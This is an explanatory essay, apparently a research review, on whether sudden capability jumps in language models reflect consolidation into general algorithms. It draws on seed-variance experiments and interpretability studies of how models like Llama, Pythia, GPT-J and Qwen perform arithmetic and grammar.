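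In the experiments with 20 runs, the results for the smaller model depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture. With 5 percent, most runs scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the models didn't answer with one of the four letters. With 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one that still failed and one that scored at or above the guessing level. Once the share passed 20 percent, every run beat guessing. For the larger model, every run beat guessing with only 10 percent.

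All-or-nothing scoring hid differences among the failed runs. When Zhao and colleagues instead measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the successful runs remained a distinct group. The failed runs, which had all scored near zero accuracy, also formed clusters.

These runs are decent evidence that luck can decide whether a language model picks up a skill, but the skill is narrow. The smaller Qwen model scored 39.5 percent before its top layers were replaced, and the lower layers kept their training, so the models mainly had to relearn how to turn knowledge into an answer letter. The two sizes are also hard to compare because the larger model went through the training mixture five times and the smaller one only twice.

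### Two rules for forming a question

The results on English grammar say more about what a network has learned, because the score reveals which rule it uses. The task is to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give this example:

- Statement: My unicorn who doesn't sing does move.
- Correct question: Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?
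- Wrong question: Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?

The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Linguists call it hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses fit inside each other. The wrong question comes from a linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first.

The networks were trained only on questions for which both rules give the same result, such as the one formed from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The test contained only sentences for which the rules give different results. A network that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent on this test, and one that always uses the linear rule scores zero. Both score 100 percent on new sentences of the kind used in training.

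Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per setting. The three-layer networks scored about 70 percent on the test, which means they followed the hierarchical rule on some sentences and the linear rule on others. Most of the six-layer networks applied one rule throughout, though some of these applied the wrong one.

Larger networks were therefore more systematic, but size didn't determine which rule they settled on. An average could hide this change completely. If, for example, 70 percent of the six-layer networks always used the hierarchical rule and 30 percent always used the linear one, their average would be 70 percent, the same as for the three-layer networks, although hardly any of them would behave like a three-layer network.

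A network that follows the linear rule has also learned a general procedure rather than a collection of special cases. The rule is short, gives an answer for every sentence in the task, and fits all of the training questions, although English uses a different rule.

### What tips the balance

Qin and colleagues found that the training data strongly influenced which rule the networks learned. Besides forming questions, their six-layer networks were trained to repeat statements word for word. These statements could contain a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", without revealing the answer to any question. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data included no statements of this kind, but the networks strongly favored that rule when all the statements they repeated were of this kind.

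With a mixture of statements, chance played a larger part. Some runs settled on one rule and some on the other, while others never settled. Their test scores swung up and down during training even though they stayed perfect on familiar kinds of questions. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by the average change in accuracy between copies saved 2,000 steps apart:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \lvert \text{accuracy}_t - \text{accuracy}_{t-1} \rvert$$

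where $T$ is the set of saved copies. The runs with low instability ended at either 100 percent or zero, whatever the mixture. This suggests some caution about the three-layer networks. A final score of 70 percent could mean that a network has settled into using different rules for different sentences, or that training stopped partway through a swing.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the repeated statements, the networks were stable but used the hierarchical rule only on structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, many switched back and forth between rules. With 50 or more, they reliably applied the hierarchical rule to new structures. Six layers were therefore enough for a general rule, but the networks learned one only when the data were varied enough to make narrower solutions fail.

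### Repeated runs of larger language models

Full pretraining runs often look more stable than these experiments. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten random seeds at each of Pythia's five smallest model sizes. Average scores and the main phases of training were very similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and the training loss had spiked in both.

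Models with similar scores may still have learned different things. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the models' answers question by question, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models of the same size ended up at about 0.5. If each of four options is equally common, that means they chose the same answer about 62 percent of the time. This fits with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that single skills, such as copying, appeared at different times in Pythia models depending on the seed. A benchmark that averages over many skills can be stable even if each skill depends partly on chance.

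We also can't learn from the Pythia models what happens to skills that none of them has, and all of them were guessing on the harder tests. Madaan and colleagues' ten models with 7 billion parameters have the same limitation. Their MMLU scores typically differed by only about half a percentage point, but all ten were still near chance when training stopped. A split between successes and failures might have appeared around the point where MMLU scores jump, but Madaan and colleagues saw that jump only in their larger model.

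Other groups report much larger differences. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly on several benchmarks. A further test that held the data order fixed showed similar variation. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight runs reached a loss between 2.94 and 2.98, while the other three ended at 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68. A developer would notice that kind of failure during training and could start again. Zhao and colleagues' failed addition runs would be much easier to miss, because they failed only on numbers longer than those in training.

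Larger samples are rare because of the cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used mostly single runs for this reason. It includes three seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. These scores suggest that the average is stable, but they are little evidence about any one skill. If a fifth of all runs failed to learn some skill, all three runs would still succeed about half the time.

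Nobody has a comparable sample of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Zhao and colleagues used networks that were either small or shared most of their weights, and they call for tests that repeat full pretraining from different seeds. Until someone runs these tests, it's unclear how much of any famous jump was luck. For example, OpenAI reported one GPT-3 model per size, so the leap in two-digit addition at 13 billion parameters could reflect an unusually good run at that size, an unusually bad one at 6.7 billion, or a change that nearly every seed would have shown.

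## What pretrained models do inside when they do arithmetic

The best-known jumps were in arithmetic, and rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers made those jumps look gradual. Neither result shows how a model works out that 226 − 68 is 158. Outside researchers can't examine GPT-3's internals, but several groups have since examined those of open models that can add and subtract, and Anthropic has examined those of one of its own models. They have found a good deal of structure, but nothing as general as the method taught in school.

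### The circuit for short problems

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion) on prompts like "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. These models read each such number as a single token. The researchers kept only problems whose answer is also a single token, so the whole calculation happens in one pass through the network.

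The researchers used patching to find the parts that matter. They ran a model on "226 - 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability moved from 158 to 38. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three heads took part in all four operations. One copied the first number to the last position, another copied the operator, and the third copied the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer.

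When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance. This figure, which they call faithfulness, compares the score the model gives to the correct answer with the highest score it gives to any token, rather than measuring accuracy. It covers only problems that the full model gets right.

Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the layer's output in proportion to that number. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were needed for high faithfulness. Many of them respond to simple patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a digit in a certain place, or two equal numbers.

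Nikankin and colleagues classed 91 percent of the top neurons as heuristics of this kind. To test a neuron against a rule that covered 500 problems, for example, they took the 500 problems that activated the neuron most and counted a match if more than 60 percent of them fitted the rule. This test is demanding for narrow rules. If a rule covers a tenth of all problems, only about 10 percent of an unrelated neuron's top problems would fit it by chance. The test is much weaker for a rule like "the first number is even", which about 50 percent would fit by chance. The researchers also drew up their list of rules after looking at the neurons. The 91 percent figure therefore means that a person can roughly describe when most of the important neurons are active, but the descriptions may be incomplete.

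### How partial rules add up to 158

Suppose four neurons respond to 226 − 68. The first is the real neuron for results between 150 and 180, and the other three are invented examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppose also that each neuron makes numbers that fit its rule 20 times as likely, relative to numbers that don't.

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | 5 in the tens place | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Rules satisfied |
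|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 152 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 148 | no | no | yes | no | 1 |

No single rule comes close to identifying the answer. The first allows 31 numbers and the last allows 333. But if the model initially gives every number from 0 to 999 equal probability, the four rules together give 158 a probability of 69 percent.

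The probability of 158 falls to 24 percent without the rule about the tens place, but it is still well above that of every other number. Without the rule about ending in 8, the numbers 152, 155 and 158 are equally likely.

The real model also depends only partly on any one type of heuristic. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the heuristic fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. In a second experiment, they used only a problem's numbers and correct answer to predict which heuristics it should involve, then switched off neurons from those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. I find this the most convincing result in the paper, because it tests whether the heuristic labels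 given to neurons predict what those neurons do.

The mistakes also fit this picture. On problems that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong, the heuristic neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average.

However, to follow a rule like "the result is between 150 and 180", a neuron needs some estimate of 226 − 68. The rule describes when the neuron is active, but it doesn't explain how the network works out that the difference falls in that range. A set of such neurons could therefore depend on a fairly systematic calculation.

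### The rules during training

Nikankin and colleagues also followed the heuristics through Pythia's training, using copies saved every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had the same role rose gradually. In the earlier copies, those neurons accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution, and the rest came from heuristics that later faded. In every copy, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

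This is quite unlike modular addition in small networks, where an algorithm replaced memorized answers. But the analysis starts at step 23,000 because that was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so it leaves out the first 16 percent of training, when the ability appeared. If Pythia began by memorizing sums, or if part of the circuit formed abruptly, the analysis would not show it.

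Pythia is also a poor model in which to look for a general algorithm, because at the end of training it got only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions right.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reached a rather different conclusion about some of the same models. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B adding two numbers from 0 to 99. When the prompts included instructions, the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the sums right, respectively.

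They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on four circles:

$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Counting up by ten goes once around the circle with $T = 10$, so a number's position on that circle gives its last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal values for a number with values from a fitted helix. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real values and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. At the last position, the internal values closely matched the helix for the sum, $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network does.

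Take 47 + 38. If the four circles have equal weight and each candidate $c$ scores $\cos(2\pi(85-c)/T)$ on each of them, the totals are:

| Candidate | $T=2$ | $T=5$ | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

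The short circles determine the last digit, the long one determines the tens digit, and the number's size is needed to rule out 185. There is no separate step for carrying the 1. With equal weights, the closest competing answers below 100 are off by exactly 10.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This process is more orderly than "bag of heuristics" suggests. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle stage combines two helices into a third, which is the actual addition. The helix for the sum also explained less of what Llama 3.1 8B does, and they allow that rotation may be one method among several. So they have good evidence about how the models represent numbers but weaker evidence about the algorithm.

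### Separate digits and rough size

*Modular Arithmetic* found separate mechanisms for each digit when two sizes of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 7B solved three-digit problems. All three models read a number like 347 as one token, so nothing in the input separates its digits. The researchers looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then copied those neurons' values from one problem into another.

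For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units neurons from the second problem into the first should change 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. When a swap worked only partly, the other digits mostly stayed the same.

On average, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three groups, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The groups for addition and subtraction overlapped by only 9 to 20 percent among the top 100 neurons.

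The main experiments left out sums that involve carrying. A follow-up copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If those neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so something else in the network seems to handle carries.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a possible mechanism for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. On this account, the model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes it. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught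 in school, including the carry.

They checked the paths by changing the model's internal values. Suppressing the signal for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. But suppressing the signal for "ends in 9" gave 91, though 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so this description of the paths isn't exact.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text other than arithmetic problems. The model used it to complete the publication year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can therefore apply its table of one-digit sums in contexts that have little in common on the surface.

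### Carries in longer sums

A rough estimate is enough for 36 + 59, but longer numbers need more precision. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to compute the carries from columns further right before it writes the digits in those columns.

Wen and colleagues define a carry potential for each column. It adds up the columns to the right, each divided by a further factor of ten:

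$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer begins with a 6.

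The model seems to represent $\Phi$ as a continuous quantity with some noise, and to make errors when the noise pushes that quantity past a whole number. In Wen and colleagues' best fit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which implies almost no errors when $\Phi$ is 1.51, about 2 percent at 1.90 and 34 percent at 1.98. The model's actual errors followed this pattern fairly well, peaking near whole numbers.

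To see which part of the calculation caused the errors, they trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's last layer, then combined the two into a digit. This gave the right digit 86.7 percent of the time. Supplying the true column sum raised that to 90.5 percent, and supplying the true carry instead raised it to 96.0 percent. So the model is much better at adding up a column than at working out the carry.

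This finding may help explain an error that Bie and colleagues found in much stronger models. GPT-5 and others often got the carry wrong where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. In a sum of two numbers, a column that adds up to 9 puts the potential for the next column between 0.9 and 1.1, and one that adds up to 10 puts it between 1.0 and 1.2. These are the cases where a noisy estimate would fail. Nobody has looked for a carry potential inside GPT-5, but the errors look more like those of an estimate than I would have guessed from the behavior alone.

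A carry potential is harder to classify than a range heuristic. It is general in the sense that one procedure covers every column. But the school method computes each carry exactly for numbers of any length, while an estimate with limited precision can't separate 1.9999 from 2.0000, however much the model is trained. Wen and colleagues' evidence also comes mostly from what they could read off the last layer, and they did not trace the circuit that computes the potential.

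### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model has one method for addition, it should use that method whether the problem appears as "44 + 22", as a story about apples or as a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) searched three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, for the neurons most important to each format. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them destroyed it.

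They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this fixed more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons fixed almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The claim of a shared circuit seems right for the later layers. The repair is less impressive than the percentages suggest. The copied neurons push the model toward particular answers, so copying them from a correct run more or less supplied the answer. The failed run may have gone wrong earlier, for example in working out which numbers to add.

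The shared neurons sometimes had different roles in different formats. For addition, 54 percent of them belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats. For the other operations, 20 to 25 percent did, although partial agreement was much higher.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether sharing predicts success. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on additions and subtractions written in digits or in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1 percent of MLP neurons with the greatest estimated effect on the model's own answer. Overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either.

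| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit are also in the English one, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

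Sharing predicts generalization, but the correlations across models are the weaker part of the evidence. With 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.75 could easily reflect a true correlation of 0.4 or 0.9. Some other factor, such as more training text in the language, might also raise both overlap and accuracy.

The comparison within each model avoids that problem. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each model used the digit circuit on each problem written in words. In English, 12 of the 13 models used it significantly more on problems they got right. Models almost always failed when they barely used the circuit, but they could still fail for other reasons when they did use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure predicted success in English about as well as the model's own uncertainty did, but considerably less well in Spanish and Italian.

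De Varda and colleagues say they can't link their circuits to algorithms. Shared circuits are evidence that a model reuses machinery, but that machinery could be either a general procedure or a set of rules about ranges and remainders.

### One mechanism at several levels

Much of the disagreement between these studies is about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the bag of heuristics and the helix are partly two accounts of the same networks. The accounts are also fairly easy to reconcile. A neuron that responds to numbers with remainder 2 when divided by 5 could be taking input from the circle with $T = 5$ and becoming active only near one point on it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important neurons using waves with the helix's four periods plus a term for size, the description kept about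 75 percent of the real neurons' performance.

*Modular Arithmetic* suggests something similar about digits. In a small, informal check, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results belonged to the units group. Anthropic's rough-size and last-digit paths also resemble the range and remainder rules, organized into stages.

The remaining disagreement is whether these parts amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say they don't, because the answer comes from an unordered sum of many small contributions, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see an algorithm in the systematic way the model represents and combines numbers to produce those contributions. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding as an open question.

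I think the more useful question is how widely the mechanism applies, and on that question the evidence favors Nikankin and colleagues. A general algorithm for addition would work on numbers of any length. Researchers have fitted the helix only to numbers below 100, and in GPT-J the representation changes abruptly at 100. The digit groups leave out the carry, and Qwen3-4B only estimates it, with errors near whole numbers. Many of the parts cover a wide range of inputs, such as every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but nobody has found a pretrained model that combines them into an exact procedure for numbers of any length.

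### Larger models and the original jumps

If scale brought consolidation, larger models should have fewer rules, each covering more problems. None of these studies measured that directly. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as in the 8-billion one. They also found that switching off the heuristics that matched a problem had a stronger effect in both Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J, and they suggest that the 70-billion model has a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. The 70-billion model got 99 percent of multiplication problems right, compared with 84 percent for the 8-billion model, but both got 97 percent on addition.

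In the digit experiments, swapping the neurons for the units digit changed the answer as intended in 51 percent of additions in the smaller Llama model but only 24 percent in the larger one, with similar gaps for the tens and hundreds digits. The larger model may have several ways to compute each digit, so that changing one isn't enough, which would be close to the opposite of consolidation. The method may instead have missed more of the relevant neurons in the larger model.

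How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter as much as its size. A Llama model has to produce 578 as a single token, whereas Gemma 2 9B writes the 5 first and can work out the other digits afterwards. *Modular Arithmetic* found that Gemma had a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit it was about to write, a smaller group for the tens digit and none for the units digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit, because the school method of arithmetic depends on separating the digits.

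None of these studies examined the models in which researchers first saw the jumps. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J are close in size to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the largest below the jump. They got 77.2 and 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, while that GPT-3 model got at most 19.6 percent on two-digit addition. The prompts, training data and exact range of numbers all differed. To find out what changed at the jump, researchers would need to compare circuits in two models from the same family, one just below the jump and one just above it.

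## What a jump does and does not show about consolidation

If researchers compared two models from the same family, one just below a jump and one just above it, and found a new circuit in the larger one, that would explain the jump. But it wouldn't show that a general algorithm had replaced many narrow rules.

If all-or-nothing scoring is the only cause of a jump, the jump is no evidence of consolidation. Consolidation could still be happening gradually, because exact-match scores can jump late whether a network is strengthening its old heuristics or slowly replacing them. If a new circuit caused the jump, the network may still not have consolidated, because the circuit could be one more heuristic, and even a general circuit could work alongside the old heuristics without replacing them.

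How much a jump should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often networks jump when they consolidate than when they don't. If $C$ means that a network consolidated and $J$ means that its score jumped, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid J)}{P(\text{not } C \mid J)} = \frac{P(J \mid C)}{P(J \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

In a made-up example, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a network has consolidated. Exact-match scores jump in 60 percent of networks that consolidate and 50 percent of those that don't. A jump should then raise the estimate to 23 percent, and a smooth curve should lower it to 17 percent. If a continuous metric jumped in the same 60 percent of consolidating networks but in only 20 percent of the others, a jump would raise the estimate from 20 to 43 percent. Nobody has measured the real frequencies, but there are cases of both kinds.

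### Cases with and without a jump

| | Consolidation found | No consolidation found |
|---|---|---|
| **Jump** | Modular addition in a small network: an algorithm replaces memorized answers, and the loss on unseen sums drops suddenly during training | Induction heads: a copying circuit forms abruptly during training, with no sign that it replaces older heuristics |
| **No jump** | Question formation: small networks mix two rules and most larger ones use a single rule, but both rules give the right answer to familiar questions | Arithmetic in Pythia: heuristics build up gradually from training step 23,000 onward |

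Only the top left cell has solid evidence, and that evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task. The evidence for the question-formation case is weak because it compares separate networks of different sizes, so nobody observed a network switch from one rule to another. The evidence in the right-hand column is also weaker than it looks, since failing to find consolidation doesn't prove that none occurred. Pythia could do arithmetic by step 23,000, so the ability may have jumped before then.

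GPT-3's leap in two-digit addition belongs in the top row, but outside researchers can't tell which column it belongs in.

### Looking for a shared mechanism

Four tests provide more direct evidence of consolidation than the shape of a curve:

1. One mechanism serves many types of input.
2. Disabling that mechanism harms performance on all of them.
3. Older heuristics lose their causal role.
4. Performance holds outside the training range.

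To look for a shared mechanism, researchers find the circuit for each type of input and count the parts the circuits share. If two circuits have 40 parts each and share 30 of them, they have 50 distinct parts in total, so their overlap is 30/50, or 0.6.

But unrelated tasks can share many components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP layers, which plausibly do work that any task needs. The 0.56 figure comes from one standard method for estimating which components matter. Circuits that two different methods found for the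 same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

By contrast, circuits for different tasks shared almost no individual neurons, except for the easy and hard versions of the same science test. But circuits for different examples of one task didn't share many either. In a typical case, only about 4 percent of the neurons in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits, compared with 89 percent for heads and layers. A model can therefore seem to have one mechanism for addition or a great many, depending on whether we compare heads and layers or individual neurons. Since unrelated tasks share so few neurons, I'd put more weight on the neurons that de Varda and colleagues found in common between sums in digits and sums in words than on shared layers.

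The measured overlap also depends on the cutoff for including a part. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that in Gemma-9B, a Google model, arithmetic shared slightly more of its important heads with word problems than with grammar, but a looser cutoff reversed the order. It's hard to know what counts as a high overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task.

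A better check is to run one task's circuit by itself on another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) did this in five models and found that arithmetic circuits mostly transferred poorly to grammar tasks, which is decent evidence that the two kinds of task use separate mechanisms. But even a circuit that transferred between two arithmetic tasks could be a bag of heuristics that both tasks use.

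### Disabling it

To test whether a mechanism is necessary, researchers set its output to zero or to an average value and measure how much accuracy falls on each type of input. They need to compare this drop with the drop from disabling an equally large random set of parts, because removing almost any part harms a network somewhat. They also need to measure accuracy on unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani's results show why the unrelated tasks matter. For most tasks, disabling the task's own circuit of heads and layers did more harm than disabling random parts, but disabling another task's circuit did almost as much harm as disabling its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with the other. For neuron circuits, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. A researcher who disabled a few important layers and tested only different kinds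 of addition would see them all fail together, and might wrongly conclude that they shared an addition algorithm.

Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani disabled only the heads and layers that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

The test can also miss a real mechanism, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the disabled one. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part was unused.

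### Checking whether older rules lose their role

To find out whether a general algorithm has replaced a heuristic, researchers need to identify the heuristic in an early copy of the model, then disable it in both early and late copies. If the model has replaced it, disabling it should do less harm in later copies while the model's performance holds up. But disabling a part may also do less harm because another part has taken over the same job.

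This happens in the Pythia models that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks through 300 billion tokens of training. One of its four tasks was to complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The circuit for this task has three stages. Some attention heads detect that John has appeared twice, others steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. Other heads in the last stage make the repeated name less likely.

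In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each stage and found no dramatic shift when individual heads changed roles. The stages generally accounted for more than half of the effect they were tested for, and the heads that directly affected the output accounted for more than 70 percent.

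This is good evidence that a method can outlast the parts that carry it out. It doesn't show whether the method replaced a cruder one, because Tigges and colleagues identified the method in the finished model and started measuring only once every type of head was present. They also warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible methods.

Xu also disabled heads that had lost their original role. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the first induction heads to form and those present at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. A circuit can have an overlap that low without replacing any heads, for example if it starts with one head and gains two more. In OLMo, the circuit only gained heads, but in Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads stopped attending to the token that an induction head should copy.

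Xu disabled these heads and measured the change in accuracy on sequences of random tokens that required induction:

| Heads disabled | Change when the circuit first formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, all heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE, one that became an attention sink | – | −0.3 points |
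| OLMoE, one that became a repeat detector | – | −3.1 points |

Heads that later became attention sinks, putting most of their weight on the first token, no longer mattered for induction. Those that began attending to earlier copies of the current token still mattered, because finding the earlier copy is part of induction. The repeat detector in the last row had once given the token to be copied 156 times as much attention as a typical token. By the end it gave that token no special attention, yet disabling the head lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when total accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4 to 5 percent. Judging by attention patterns alone, one would have wrongly concluded that this head no longer contributed to induction.

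Xu had one training run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that became repeat detectors, so it's unclear how common that change is. The turnover is not consolidation, because the heads that joined later did the same copying as the ones that left, and the rule did not become more general.

### Testing outside the training range

Researchers can test whether a network has learned a general algorithm by training it on limited inputs and testing it on others. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. This method works well when researchers control the training data, but they often can't tell which inputs are new to a large pretrained model.

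A network can pass the test without a general algorithm, because heuristics may work a little beyond the training range. For example, a network trained on numbers of up to 35 digits might pass at 40 and still fail at 400. A network that has a general algorithm can also fail, because the algorithm depends on supporting parts. It might have a correct rule for carrying but pick the wrong digits to add in a long number.

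A general rule can also be the wrong one, such as always moving the first auxiliary verb to form a question. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the network's answers are right and which rule would produce them.

The small network that learned modular addition passes all four tests, at least for the one modulus it learned. Its circles handle every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data. The network fails without the circles and no longer needs its memorized answers. Researchers have not shown anything comparable for arithmetic in Pythia, GPT-J or Llama.

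### Features that change while accuracy stays flat

The best candidate for consolidation without a jump in a pretrained model comes from grammar. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, a network that learns a common list of features for several saved copies of a model. A feature here is a pattern in the internal values that responds to some kind of input, such as plural nouns. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agreed with its subject, then compared its effects in three copies:

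$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|}$$

where $E_c$ is the feature's estimated effect in copy $c$.

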